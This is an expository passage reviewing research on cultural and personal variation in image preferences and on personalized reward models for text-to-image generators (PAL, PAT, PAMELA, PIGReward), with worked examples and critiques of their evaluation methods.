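The overall score in CulturalFrames is a poor measure of beauty. It correlated more strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45), whereas quality often decides the choice when people compare images side by side, as in Pick-a-Pic. The rating form may have encouraged annotators to focus on the prompt. They had to mark the words that the image got wrong and explain the errors before giving an overall score, so those errors would have been fresh in their minds.

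Nayak and colleagues also checked how well automatic scores track these judgements. UnifiedReward is a pooled reward model built on a vision-language model, and VIEScore asks GPT-4o to grade the image. The table gives correlations with human ratings.

| Judge | Match with prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| The same model before reward training | 0.17 | 0.14 |
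| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |

In the HPSv2 study, the reward model predicted an annotator's choice better than another annotator did. Here, the best automatic scores predicted a person's judgment less well than another person did, though the gap is smaller than might be expected. All of them did badly on image quality, where UnifiedReward reached only 0.17.

UnifiedReward's training data did not target cultural content, yet training on it nearly doubled the model's correlation with people's ratings of how well images match their prompts. Some of the errors annotators penalize must therefore be ordinary rather than cultural, such as a missing queue outside a shop. HPSv2 did relatively poorly on the overall score. Nayak and colleagues suspect that its training data had too few kinds of people and prompts, but the model's age may also be a reason. HPSv2 is a tuned version of CLIP, an older model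 for matching text to images, and the plain CLIP score did badly too.

Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, tested correctness more narrowly. They generated pictures of landmarks, clothes and dishes from ten countries, and three annotators from each country compared them with real photographs. The annotators rated each picture's similarity to the photographs, match with its description and realism, but not whether they liked it. One generator, FLUX, matched descriptions best for the United States and Britain in all three categories. The lowest scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing, 1.55 for Korean food and 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture. Getting the wrong garment is a real problem for an Ethiopian user, but modelling that user's taste would not fix it.

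### Harm, seen by thirty groups

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of harm judgments. The study recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, formed by combining five ethnicities, three age bands and two genders. They judged 1,000 images from an earlier contest in which people had tried to make generators produce unsafe pictures. Between 20 and 30 of the groups rated each image. Because DIVE groups raters by ethnicity rather than country, it provides only indirect evidence about cultural difference.

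The differences between groups were real but small. A randomly chosen Black rater has a 57% chance of finding an image more harmful than a randomly chosen white rater does, where 50% would mean no difference. For women against men the figure is 55%, and for the youngest raters against the oldest it is 50.3%. If each group's ratings followed a bell curve of the same width, 57% would mean that the group averages were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. With two groups of equal size, group membership would then explain about 1.5% of the variance in ratings.

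Overall agreement among the raters was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This probably understates agreement on ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues picked images that an earlier panel had disagreed about. Hönekopp found the same effect with faces of middling attractiveness.

Narrower groups were sometimes more cohesive. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else. A value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Women and the youngest age band each scored 1.04, but young Black raters scored 1.39. If that group's agreement with outsiders were close to the overall agreement of 0.24, its internal agreement would be about 0.33, so its members would still disagree about many images.

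Small average differences can still change decisions about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety review, comparing a panel of five raters from one group with a panel of five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel usually passed as safe. These may be the images that matter most to people in those groups.

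Raters also scored both how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful others would find it. When they judged for others, the chance that a Black rater gave the higher score fell from 57% to 53%, and the figure for women fell from 55% to 52%. In Leder's experiment on faces and paintings, people's ratings also became more alike when they guessed at other people's taste. A dataset built by asking annotators what "users" would find offensive or attractive will therefore tend to understate the differences between groups.

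### Two ways to use a five-point scale

In CulturalFrames, annotators in Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several criteria, including image quality. They may have higher standards, generators may produce worse images for their prompts, or they may use the rating scale differently. The data cannot separate these explanations because each country's annotators judged images for that country's own prompts.

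A study of generated music illustrates the problem more clearly, because listeners in every country rated clips from the same set. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) used a music generator to produce clips from prompts for sweet, sour, bitter and salty music. They had 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan rate clips from 1 to 5 on twelve words, including the four tastes and emotions such as "happy" and "sad". The average rating was 2.69 in Japan and about 1.98 in the other two countries. Japanese participants chose a 1 or a 5 26% of the time, while Argentines and Italians did so almost half the time. Country had the largest effect in the statistical model, explaining 6.9% of the variance that the other factors did not explain.

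To correct for scale use, Spanio and colleagues standardized each person's ratings:

$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{that person's average}}{\text{that person's standard deviation}}$$

If one listener rates four clips 2, 3, 2, 3 and another rates them 1, 5, 1, 5, standardizing each listener's ratings turns both sets into −1, 1, −1, 1. After this correction, the overall country effect accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance.

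Standardizing was bound to remove the gap between countries, because it gives every participant, and therefore every country, an average of zero, whatever people heard. Spanio and colleagues acknowledge this, but still attribute most of the original gap to how people used the rating scale. The response patterns make that likely, but the correction can't prove it, because it would also have erased a real tendency to hear more flavour and feeling in the clips. Hönekopp had the same difficulty with judges who gave every face a low rating.

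After the correction, countries still differed in which words they attached to which clips, and these effects were as large as before, at about 2 to 3% of the remaining variance. Italians and Japanese mostly described rough, dissonant clips as "sour", while Argentines mostly described them as "bitter". The questionnaires were in three languages, so part of this difference may reflect the words for sour and bitter. Gómez-Puerto's wordless task avoids this kind of problem.

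Pairwise preferences avoid most of the trouble with rating scales, because a person who scores everything generously still has to pick one of two images. Spanio and colleagues used a similar task with audio. Participants heard two clips for the same prompt, one from the original generator and one from a version tuned on taste and music, and moved a slider towards the clip they preferred. The midpoint was 5, and higher scores favoured the tuned version. The median was 5.6 in Argentina, 5.2 in Italy and 5.0 in Japan. The difference between countries was statistically significant, but country accounted for only about 3% of the variation in participants' average preferences. Unlike a forced choice, a slider lets people avoid taking sides, so a habit of staying near the middle could have contributed to the Japanese result.

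Standardizing the scores would not fix the comparison of countries in CulturalFrames. If Japanese annotators gave low scores because generators draw Japanese scenes badly, standardizing would remove that difference too. A better design would add a common set of images for annotators in all ten countries to rate. If Japanese annotators also scored those images lower, their use of the scale or general strictness might explain the low scores. If they didn't, the problem would probably be the images of Japan.

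### Who stands for a country

Bayramli and colleagues list having only three annotators per country as a limitation, and it is a serious one. Suppose people within a country differ in how strictly they rate, with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the averages of two three-person panels then has a standard error of about 0.8, even if the two countries are identical. To detect a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation reliably, a study would need roughly 250 people from each country. Having the same three people rate more images wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from who happened to be on each panel.

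Differences between countries may also reflect how annotators were recruited. Bayramli and colleagues recruited annotators for Azerbaijan, Pakistan, Ethiopia, South Korea and Indonesia through college communities, but used the paid survey platform Prolific for the other five countries. All three of the lowest scores quoted above came from college recruits, although the Korean recruits gave some of the highest marks for how closely generated landmarks resembled real ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between Ethiopia and the United States comes from the images and how much from differences between the groups of annotators.

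The other samples have similar imbalances. Spanio's Japanese participants had an average age of 27 and were mostly women, while the Argentines averaged 42 and were evenly split. The rating analysis adjusted for gender and for experience with music and food, but not for age. In CulturalFrames, 78% of the Chilean sample and 68% of the Chinese sample were male. Online panels in poorer countries probably also over-represent educated, urban people, who may have more in common with online panellists elsewhere than with rural people in their own country.

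In CulturalFrames, annotators over 45 gave images an average score of 0.68 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.75 from those under 25. Japan had the oldest panel, with an average age of 44, and some of the lowest scores. Age explains only part of this, because Japanese annotators' scores were 0.06 to 0.13 below the ten-country average in every age band.

### Differences inside a country

CulturalFrames also allows a rough comparison of gaps between and within countries. Annotators in Brazil gave one of the highest average scores for how well images matched the prompt, about 0.83, and those in Japan gave the lowest, about 0.57. The gap was wider between age groups in Chile, where annotators under 25 averaged 0.77 and those over 45 averaged 0.45. Chilean women averaged 0.80 and men 0.68, while in China men scored higher than women by 0.10. Nayak and colleagues note that random splits of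 the annotators differ by only 0.01, but that figure is for the whole dataset. Chile had 35 annotators with an average age of 31, so its over-45 group must have been tiny, and a few strict people could have produced most of the age gap.

Hönekopp's experiment with faces and judges of three races also suggests that taste differs more between individuals than between groups, since mixing races only slightly raised the share of stable taste that was particular to each judge. Neither result shows how much liking for generated images differs between countries. None of CulturalFrames, Bayramli's dataset and DIVE records how much people in several countries like the same picture.

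How much a country label helps a reward model depends on how much preferences differ between countries. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of users, and each user prefers either saturated or muted images and picks the preferred kind nine times in ten. If 55% of users in the first country and 45% in the second prefer saturated images, a pooled reward model can predict these choices with at most 50% accuracy. Adding the country label raises accuracy to 54%, while knowing each user's own preference would raise it to 90%. If the split were 80% against 20%, the label alone would raise accuracy to 74%, though a survey could report either split as a "significant cultural difference".

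## Reward models with a short list of weights for each user

A user's country only weakly predicts which images they will prefer, so a personalized reward model has to learn from the user's own choices. It can't learn all its parameters from them, because a single user may supply only a few dozen comparisons. PickScore has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than half a million comparisons.

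The usual solution is to learn nearly everything from the whole population and fit only a few numbers to each person. A shared network scores every image on K dimensions, for example how saturated it is and how tightly it frames its subject. Each person gets a user vector, which in the simplest models is a list of K weights, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores:

$$r_u(x) = w_{u,1}\,s_1(x) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,s_K(x)$$

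Here s is an image's score on a dimension and w is the user's weight on that dimension. Suppose the same network scores two images for Maria and Tom. Image A scores 2 for saturation and 0 for tight framing, while image B scores 0 and 1. Maria's weights are 1 and 0.5, so A's reward for her is 2 and B's is 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will choose A 82% of the time. Tom's weights are −1 and 0.5, so his rewards are −2 and 0.5, and the model predicts that he will choose A 8% of the time.

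When a new user arrives, the developer keeps the network fixed and fits only that user's weights. The log-odds of choosing image A over image B are the weighted sum of the differences between the two images' scores, so this is an ordinary logistic regression. The weights can only express tastes that the dimensions cover. If no combination of scores separates saturated images from muted ones, the model can't capture a user's preference for muted images, even from a thousand choices.

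### Users as mixtures of prototypes

The dimensions can be imaginary users instead of visual features. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of K such imaginary users, called prototypes. The model infers the prototypes' tastes from everybody's choices, without anyone deciding in advance what each prototype should stand for.

In the version called PAL-A, each prototype has an ideal point, which represents its perfect image. A real user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes' points, and the reward falls with an image's squared distance from it:

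$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k, \qquad r_u(x) = -\lVert f(x) - f(a_u)\rVert^2$$

The p's are the prototypes' ideal points, and f is a shared network that maps each image and its prompt to a point in a space where distance should match how different two images seem to people. An ideal point can represent a preference for a middle value. If Maria likes medium saturation best, her reward peaks there and falls on both sides, whereas a single weight on saturation would always favour one extreme.

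The other version, PAL-B, lets what a prototype wants depend on the prompt c. Each prototype has a mapping g that turns the prompt into a direction in the shared space, and the reward is higher for images that lie further in that direction:

$$r_u(x; c) = \Big\langle f(x), \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,g_k(c) \Big\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\langle f(x), g_k(c)\rangle$$

A prototype can therefore give high rewards to both muted forests and saturated carnivals. On the right-hand side, each user's reward is a weighted average of the prototypes' rewards, so PAL-B has the same form as the weighted sum above.

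In both versions, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so every user lies between the prototypes. If one prototype has a saturation weight of 1 and the other has −1, a user whose true weight is −2 can be assigned a weight no lower than −1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest that a future version could keep learning new prototypes.

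*PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, ICML 2026) also builds each user's reward from K base user types, fitting the weights by logistic regression on the user's pairwise preferences. It describes the reward as a linear combination, which can generally include negative weights, so such a model could represent someone who dislikes whatever a base type likes. The main results are win rates for generated images, which test the reward and the generator together, so they don't show how accurately the fitted weights predict a user's choices.

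### How many choices a user has to make

PAL's main theoretical result concerns the number of choices that each user must supply. Let D be the number of values that represent an image, N the number of users in the training data, and m the number of choices from each. For a linear version of PAL-A, Chen and colleagues prove that the extra error from learning on limited data is at most of the order of

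$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{N\,m}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first two terms in the numerator are the cost of learning what users share, and a larger population spreads that cost more thinly. Once N is at least of the order of D², the bound shrinks to about √(K/m). The number of choices needed from each user then grows with K, whereas an earlier result without prototypes had it growing with D. With 1,000 values per image and five prototypes, that would be a saving of roughly 200 times.

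For a new user, the bound has two parts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

The second part shrinks as the new user makes more choices. The first depends only on how many people the prototypes were learned from, so more choices from the new user won't improve poor prototypes.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. With 1,000 values per image, D² is a million, while Pick-a-Pic v2 has only about 5,000 users. The proof also assumes that people compare items drawn uniformly at random from a sphere, which is very different from comparing two answers to the same prompt. The theorem gives a good reason to expect that a shared structure reduces the number of choices needed, but a developer can't use it to calculate how many to ask for.

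The experiments that support learning from a few choices mostly test easy cases. In one, users compared summaries of Reddit posts. After ten choices from each new user, PAL predicted their other choices with 91.6% accuracy, close to the 92.8% for users it had already seen. A method that treated all new users alike got about 55%. But preferences in this dataset depended only on length. Most users preferred longer summaries and the rest preferred shorter ones, so a few choices were enough to tell which group someone belonged to. In a simulation with more varied users, PAL needed about 40 choices from a new user to come close to its accuracy for users it had already seen.

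Chen and colleagues created a similar situation with images. They added colour filters to pairs from Pick-a-Pic and invented two groups of users, one that preferred red tones and one that preferred blue. When there were as many filtered pairs as original ones, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a pooled reward. This shows that PAL can detect a clear division in taste.

It is much less clear that PAL found personal tastes in Pick-a-Pic's real choices. On pairs from the newer version of the dataset that were in neither model's training data, PAL scored 70.0% and PickScore 68.0%. Training PAL on the newer version raised its score to 70.5%. PAL adds a small network to a frozen image model, so it trains only 6.3 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as PickScore. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats the earlier models even with K = 1. A single prototype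 gives every user the same reward, so the improvement isn't evidence of personal taste. The test also covered only users seen in training, so it doesn't show whether a few choices are enough to place a new user among real tastes in images.

They suggest that Pick-a-Pic may contain little disagreement, because a small share of users supplied much of the data and because strict instructions make annotators' choices more uniform. The second explanation fits hired annotators better than Pick-a-Pic's volunteers, who judged images for their own prompts.

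### Fifty scores for every image

*Personalize at Test Time* finds a large benefit from personal weights in the same dataset. Its method, PAT, starts from visual attributes instead of prototypes. A vision-language model marked about 512 attributes as present or absent in each of 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images. The attributes came from ViPer, an earlier personalization system, and cover 21 categories such as colour palette, composition and mood.

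Fitting 512 weights to a few dozen choices would mostly capture noise, so PAT compresses the attributes with an autoencoder. One neural network reduces the input to a short code, and a second is trained to rebuild the input from that code. Attributes that tend to occur together can share part of the code, and 50 numbers per image were enough.

PAT then trains an evaluator to produce 50 scores directly from an image and its prompt. Each score is trained to be higher for the image that people chose than for the one they rejected. For the one-third of training pairs that differ most on a given dimension, that dimension's score is also trained to rank the two images in the same order as the autoencoder's code. Each score is therefore closer to a general quality score that leans towards one dimension than to a neutral measurement of colour or framing, and a user's weights determine which scores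 count most.

Each user's weights are the sum of a population part G, which is the same for everyone, and a personal deviation b. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model. PAT chooses G and all the deviations together to maximize

$$\sum_u \sum_i \log \sigma\big((G + b_u)\cdot \Delta s_{u,i}\big) \;-\; \gamma \sum_u \lVert b_u \rVert^2$$

where Δs is the list of differences between the chosen and the rejected image's scores. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit to the recorded choices. The second penalizes large deviations, with γ setting how strongly. A user with no recorded choices gets G, and each choice can then pull the weights away from it.

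PAT also alternates between fitting the users' weights with the evaluator fixed and updating the evaluator's scoring layers with the weights fixed. The paper then uses the fitted rewards to steer an image generator.

### A user who keeps choosing muted images

A single dimension is enough to show how the penalty works. Suppose the population weight on saturation is 1.0 and the penalty is b²/2. A new user sees pairs that differ by one unit of saturation and nothing else, and chooses the muted image every time. After n choices, the best deviation is the one that maximizes

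$$n \log \sigma\big(-(1 + b)\big) - \frac{b^2}{2}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives b = −nσ(1 + b), which a computer can solve by trying values of b.

| Muted images chosen | Fitted weight on saturation | Predicted chance of choosing the saturated image next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 10 | −1.2 | 22% |

After the user chooses one muted image, the model still predicts the majority's taste. This is reasonable, because someone with the typical weight of 1.0 would choose the muted image 27% of the time. After two such choices it predicts either image with equal probability, and from the third onwards it predicts that the user will prefer muted images. Only users whose taste differs from the majority's have to wait for good predictions.

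The size of the weight takes more choices to learn than its sign. Suppose the user chooses muted images nine times in ten, which corresponds to a weight of −2.2. After ten choices, nine of them muted, the fitted weight is −0.9. After fifty, with 45 muted, it is −1.7. The underestimate doesn't matter for pairs that differ only in saturation, but it does when the muted image is worse in some other way and the model has to predict whether the user would still choose it.

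Real pairs usually differ in several ways. Suppose the muted image is also framed more tightly by one unit, and the population has no preference about framing. After one choice, the same penalty gives weights of 0.5 on saturation and 0.5 on tight framing. The model divides the credit equally, though the user may not care about framing. Only a pair in which the tighter image is also the more saturated one can separate the two explanations. PAT has 50 dimensions to separate this way, so it needs far more than two or three choices.

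The penalty controls how much a user's weights change after each choice. The b²/2 in the example matches the assumption that *Personalize at Test Time* makes about how users vary, but the γ that worked best in its tests was 0.03, far below the 0.5 that this assumption implies. In the saturation example, a γ of 0.03 would move the weight from 1.0 to about −1.7 after a single choice. PAT's scores use their own units, so its weights may not move this much in practice. Accuracy fell from about 77.3% at a γ of 0.03 to 74.7% at a γ of 1, so a strong pull toward the population hurt predictions for the people in the test, who had all made many choices. A stronger pull might work better for a new user with only two or three choices, but a penalty tuned on heavy users wouldn't provide it.

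### PAT's test on 631 people

The test used the 631 people with the most recorded pairs in Pick-a-Pic's training data. For each person, the researchers set aside 50 pairs and trained on the rest. They repeated this with three different splits. The table gives the average accuracy for everyone and for the 120 people with 31 to 60 training pairs.

| Version | All 631 people | 31 to 60 training pairs |
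|---|---|---|
| Full PAT | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Deviations fitted separately for each user | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| Evaluator not updated | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Neither joint fitting nor evaluator updates | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| One weight vector for everybody | 69.5% | 69.3% |
| One weight vector, evaluator not updated | 65.9% | 65.1% |

Personal weights make the biggest difference, adding 7.6 points for the whole group. They also add about 8 points when the evaluator isn't retrained on these users' choices. This matters for new users, who would arrive after the evaluator's training had finished.

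The researchers also grouped people by number of training pairs: 66 people had 11 to 20, 55 had 21 to 30, 120 had 31 to 60, and 390 had more than 60. Personal weights beat the single shared vector by 5.5 to 7.9 points in every group, so even 11 to 20 choices were enough for a clear benefit in this test. However, the overall average mostly describes heavy users, and nobody had fewer than 11 training pairs, the range in which the saturation example suggests the model would perform poorly.

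Mixed-effects fitting, which fits the population part and the deviations together, should help most when a user has made few choices. It added 1.1 points for people with 21 to 30 training pairs and 0.7 for those with 31 to 60, but nothing for those with 11 to 20. The version without it still pulls each user towards a population vector, which it fits separately, so the comparison doesn't show how badly PAT would do without any information from the population.

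The way PAT compresses the attributes matters much less than the personal weights. With 20 dimensions it reached 75.3%, and going from 50 to 100 did not improve the score. Replacing the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard method that compresses data using only weighted sums, lowered the score by half a point at 50 dimensions. Grouping correlated attributes and averaging them lowered it by 1.8 points.

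Fitted weights can predict a person's choices well but describe their taste incorrectly. *Personalize at Test Time* also tested five artificial users whose true weights the researchers had chosen. Each user's reward combined five existing scores, including HPSv2 and PickScore, and the researchers fitted the weights to 100 choices. Accuracy on new pairs was around 90%. Yet for one user, the fitted weight on PickScore was 0.44 instead of 0.22, and the weight on an aesthetic score was zero instead of 0.11. When scores overlap, quite different weights can lead to nearly the same choices. It would therefore be risky to show people their user vector as a description of their taste, or to compare two people by their weights on one dimension.

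### Could the test pairs have leaked into training?

PAT found a gain of more than seven points on a dataset where PAL found little sign of personal taste. PAT's users had long histories, and its 50 dimensions may capture more than PAL's few prototypes can. Some of the difference could also come from how PAT split the pairs into training and test sets.

Kirstain and colleagues report that Pick-a-Pic's training comparisons came from only 37,523 prompts, which averages nearly 16 comparisons per prompt and fewer than nine prompts per user. Someone with 60 training pairs and 50 test pairs might have written about seven prompts. If the split is random, nearly every test pair will share its prompt with some of the training pairs.

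The images repeat too, because the chosen one stays on screen. Suppose a user asks for a dragon and prefers image A to B, then to C, then to D. If the comparison of A with C is in the test set, the other two are probably in the training set, where both shift the user's weights towards A's features. The model then correctly predicts that the user will prefer A to C, but it may have learned only that the user liked that dragon, which wouldn't help it predict their choices for unrelated prompts.

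A leak of this kind would favour personal weights over a shared vector. A person with seven prompts has 50 weights of their own, enough to fit the peculiarities of each prompt, whereas 50 weights shared by all 631 people can fit little of one person's taste on a particular prompt. Repeating the split three times doesn't guard against this, since each random split would leak in the same way.

*Personalize at Test Time* does not describe any separation by prompt or session, so the leak is likely, though its size is unknown. PAL's results give an idea of the effect of a more serious leak. More than half of the tie-free test pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 also occur in the older version's training or validation data. PAL correctly predicted 79.3% of these pairs after training on the older version and 68.7% after training on the newer one, which doesn't contain them. This gap of more than ten points comes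 from repeating the test pairs themselves, so sharing only a prompt and one of the images should matter less.

Kirstain and colleagues avoided the problem for their pooled reward. They chose 1,000 prompts by 1,000 different users, took one comparison from each for validation and testing, and removed every other comparison with those prompts from the training data. Their test set can't measure how well a model predicts a particular person's preferences, because each person contributes only one pair. A suitable test for PAT would set aside all comparisons from several of each user's prompts, preferably the most recent ones. If personal weights still beat the shared vector by seven points, they would have captured preferences that carry over from one subject to another.

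### Borrowing from similar people

The predictor that Maerten and colleagues trained on PAMELA learns a vector for each user in its training data, but doesn't fit any weights for a new user. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicts the user's rating from this vector and representations of the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, and the user's demographic details. Because the reward isn't a weighted sum of fixed scores, the user vector can change how the model responds to combinations of features.

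A new user has no learned vector, so the predictor blends those of similar people. It first makes a profile for each person by averaging numerical representations v of the images they rated, giving more weight to images with higher ratings r:

$$p_u = \frac{\sum_i r_{u,i}\,v_i}{\sum_i r_{u,i}}$$

It then finds the training users whose profiles are closest to the newcomer's and averages their learned vectors e:

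$$\hat{e}_u = \sum_{n=1}^{K} w_n\,e_n, \qquad w_n = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(p_u, p_n)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(p_u, p_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The cosine measures how closely two profiles point in the same direction, and a lower temperature τ gives more weight to the closest match. If two neighbours have cosines of 0.95 and 0.90, a temperature of 0.1 gives them weights of 62% and 38%, while a temperature of 0.01 gives the first more than 99%. In the main test, the predictor used 15 rated images from each newcomer and blended five neighbours.

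This is quick and needs little data, but the profile is a crude summary of taste. Every rating counts as positive, so the profile moves towards even the images that the user disliked. Suppose two people each rate a saturated and a muted image on a scale from 0 to 100. A generous rater gives them 90 and 70, so the saturated image makes up 56% of the profile. A harsh rater gives them 30 and 10, so its share is 75%. Both rate the saturated image 20 points higher, but the harsh rater appears to have a much stronger taste for it. Subtracting each person's average rating before weighting the images would fix this. Two people with identical tastes can also end up with different profiles if they rated different images, which could be fixed by giving every newcomer the same 15 images.

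Like PAL's mixtures, the blend can only place a newcomer's vector between those of existing users, because its weights are positive and add up to 1. With 156 people in PAMELA's training data, someone with unusual taste may have no close neighbour, but the blend will still use the five nearest users.

*Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea inside an image generator. It also represents a new user as a combination of training users' vectors, but learns the coefficients from images the new user likes instead of calculating them from similarity. Wang, Wei and colleagues chose this method because training a whole new vector on a few images overfits and gives unstable results. They also found that ordinary training taught the generator only generic preferences, so different users got similar images despite their different vectors, until they added a penalty that pushes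 users apart.

On PAMELA's unseen users, the predictor ranked 66.3% of image pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. This two-point gain is much smaller than PAT's, but the tests differ. PAMELA's unseen users supplied 15 ratings each, while most of PAT's users had more than 60 training pairs. PAMELA's pairs can also combine any two images a person rated, including images of different subjects, and many are near-ties.

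The baselines also differ. PAT's comparison changes only whether the weights are personal, whereas PAMELA's baseline, HPSv3, is a separate model trained on different data, without PAMELA's ratings. PAMELA's predictor also received each new user's age, gender and nationality. Some of the two-point difference may come from better training data or from demographics. Only a test on pairs that users rank in opposite orders can measure how well the predictor captures individual taste.

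## Reward models that read a user's past choices

A vision-language model can predict a user's taste without a user vector. Because the model takes images and text as input, a developer can put the user's past choices in the prompt, add a new pair of images, and ask which one the user would pick. The model's parameters are the same for everyone, so its answers differ between users only because their histories differ. A new user needs a few recorded choices, but no parameters have to be fitted for them.

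Ordinary vision-language models are bad at using a person's past choices to predict new ones. Three papers from 2025 tested models with seven or eight billion parameters on Pick-a-Pic users, and before any special training the models predicted between 50% and 62% of choices correctly. The papers differ mainly in how they train the model to use the history.

### How PIGReward reaches a verdict

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) presents PIGReward, which splits the work between two copies of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. For each past choice, the first copy, called the preference reasoner, receives the prompt, the chosen image and the rejected image, and writes a short explanation of why the user preferred the chosen image.

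The second copy, the reward model, receives these texts with the new prompt and the new pair of images. It lists dimensions that should matter to this user, scores both images on each one, and picks the image with the higher total. For Maria it might list mood, lighting and detail. If image A scores 8, 6 and 5 and image B scores 5, 7 and 5, the totals are 19 and 17, and the model predicts that she will choose A.

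$$r_u(x) = \sum_{d \in D_u} s_d(x)$$

This looks like the weighted sum of the previous section with every weight set to 1. A feature counts only if it is in the list of dimensions D, so choosing the list replaces choosing the weights. Overlapping entries such as "vivid colour" and "rich palette" count the same preference twice. The list can also change from one pair to the next, so the model could rank image A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible with a fixed score for each image.

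The reward model receives the reasoner's explanations of the user's past choices, but not the images themselves. If Maria chose a picture for its tight framing and the reasoner attributes her choice to the warm light, the reward model doesn't learn that the framing mattered. The reasoner also can't correct this mistake by comparing her choices, because it explains each one separately.

### Training on right and wrong reasons

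To train the reasoner, Lee and colleagues take pairs from Pick-a-Pic and have the model write two reasons for each. One explains why the chosen image is better, and the other argues for the rejected image. In both cases the model knows which image it has to defend. DPO, which works on text as well as on images, then makes the first kind of reason more probable than the second:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(j^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(j^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^-)}\right]\right)$$

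Here j⁺ and j⁻ are the right and wrong reasons, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again. A reason's score is a constant β times the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made that reason.

A reason counts as correct if it supports the image the user chose. For example, "She preferred the warm light" counts as correct whenever the user chose the warmly lit image, even if she chose it for the framing.

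The reward model learns from about 4,000 judgements by GPT-4o. For each, GPT-4o received a user's written reasons and a new pair of images, then wrote out dimensions, scores, totals and a verdict. Lee and colleagues discarded judgements with a wrong verdict, fewer than three dimensions or incorrect totals, and trained the reward model to reproduce the rest. The check on verdicts is weaker than it sounds, because in the paper's test on Pick-a-Pic, GPT-4o predicted only 46.9% of choices when it had the user's history. If it did no better on the training examples, many of the remaining judgements explain verdicts that were right only by luck.

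### What 53 comparisons can show

Lee and colleagues also built a benchmark, PIGBench. They had GPT-4o expand short, open-ended prompts into four versions each, with different styles and content, and generated one image from each version. They dropped the sets of four images that people seemed unlikely to disagree about, which left 100 sets. The benchmark has 75 user records, each containing one person's rankings of the images in 5 to 15 sets.

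The table gives accuracy on PIGBench and three older datasets. PASTA is a dataset of preferences from users who refine images over several rounds.

| Test | PIGReward | Best model without history | Untrained Qwen2-VL-7B with history | GPT-4o with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGBench | 84.9% | 67.9% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 63.8% | 59.9% | 61.5% | 46.9% |
| PIP | 77.8% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 76.2% |
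| PASTA | 75.4% | 69.9% | 50.3% | 68.8% |

PIGReward's high score on PIGBench, 84.91%, almost certainly comes from a test of only 53 comparisons, fewer than one per user. Of the 28 PIGBench scores in the paper's main comparison, 24 are multiples of 1/53. PIGReward's score is 45/53, and the 67.92% of UnifiedReward, the best model without history, is 36/53. A random percentage with two decimals would match a multiple of 1/53 less than 1% of the time. Two of the remaining scores fit if a tie earns half a point, and the last two fit totals of 46 and 41, which could result from leaving out tied pairs. The users' rankings contain at least 2,250 pairs, since 75 people each ranked at least five sets of four images and each set contains six pairs.

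With 53 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 73% to 92% for PIGReward and from about 55% to 79% for UnifiedReward. The 17-point gap between them is a difference of nine comparisons. The strength of this evidence depends on which pairs each model got wrong, and Lee and colleagues report only the totals. If PIGReward got every pair right that UnifiedReward did, plus nine more, a 9-to-0 split would be uneven enough to occur by chance only about once in 250 tests. If PIGReward alone was right on 17 pairs and UnifiedReward alone on 8, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in nine tests. PIGReward is probably the better model for such pairs, but its true advantage could be a couple of percentage points or thirty.

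Its lead over the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B is much safer, at 16 comparisons. The training clearly helped on PIGBench.

On Pick-a-Pic, the same training added only 2.2 points. The paper lists 10,000 users for this test, more than twice the number in Kirstain's training set, so the figure may count user histories rather than distinct users. If each history supplied one comparison, the gain is probably real but small. It may be smaller than on PIGBench because PIGBench's images are designed to differ in style and content, while Pick-a-Pic's pairs often show two similar attempts at the same prompt. Knowing that a user prefers illustration to photography helps predict their choice when the images differ in style, but may not help when they are similar.

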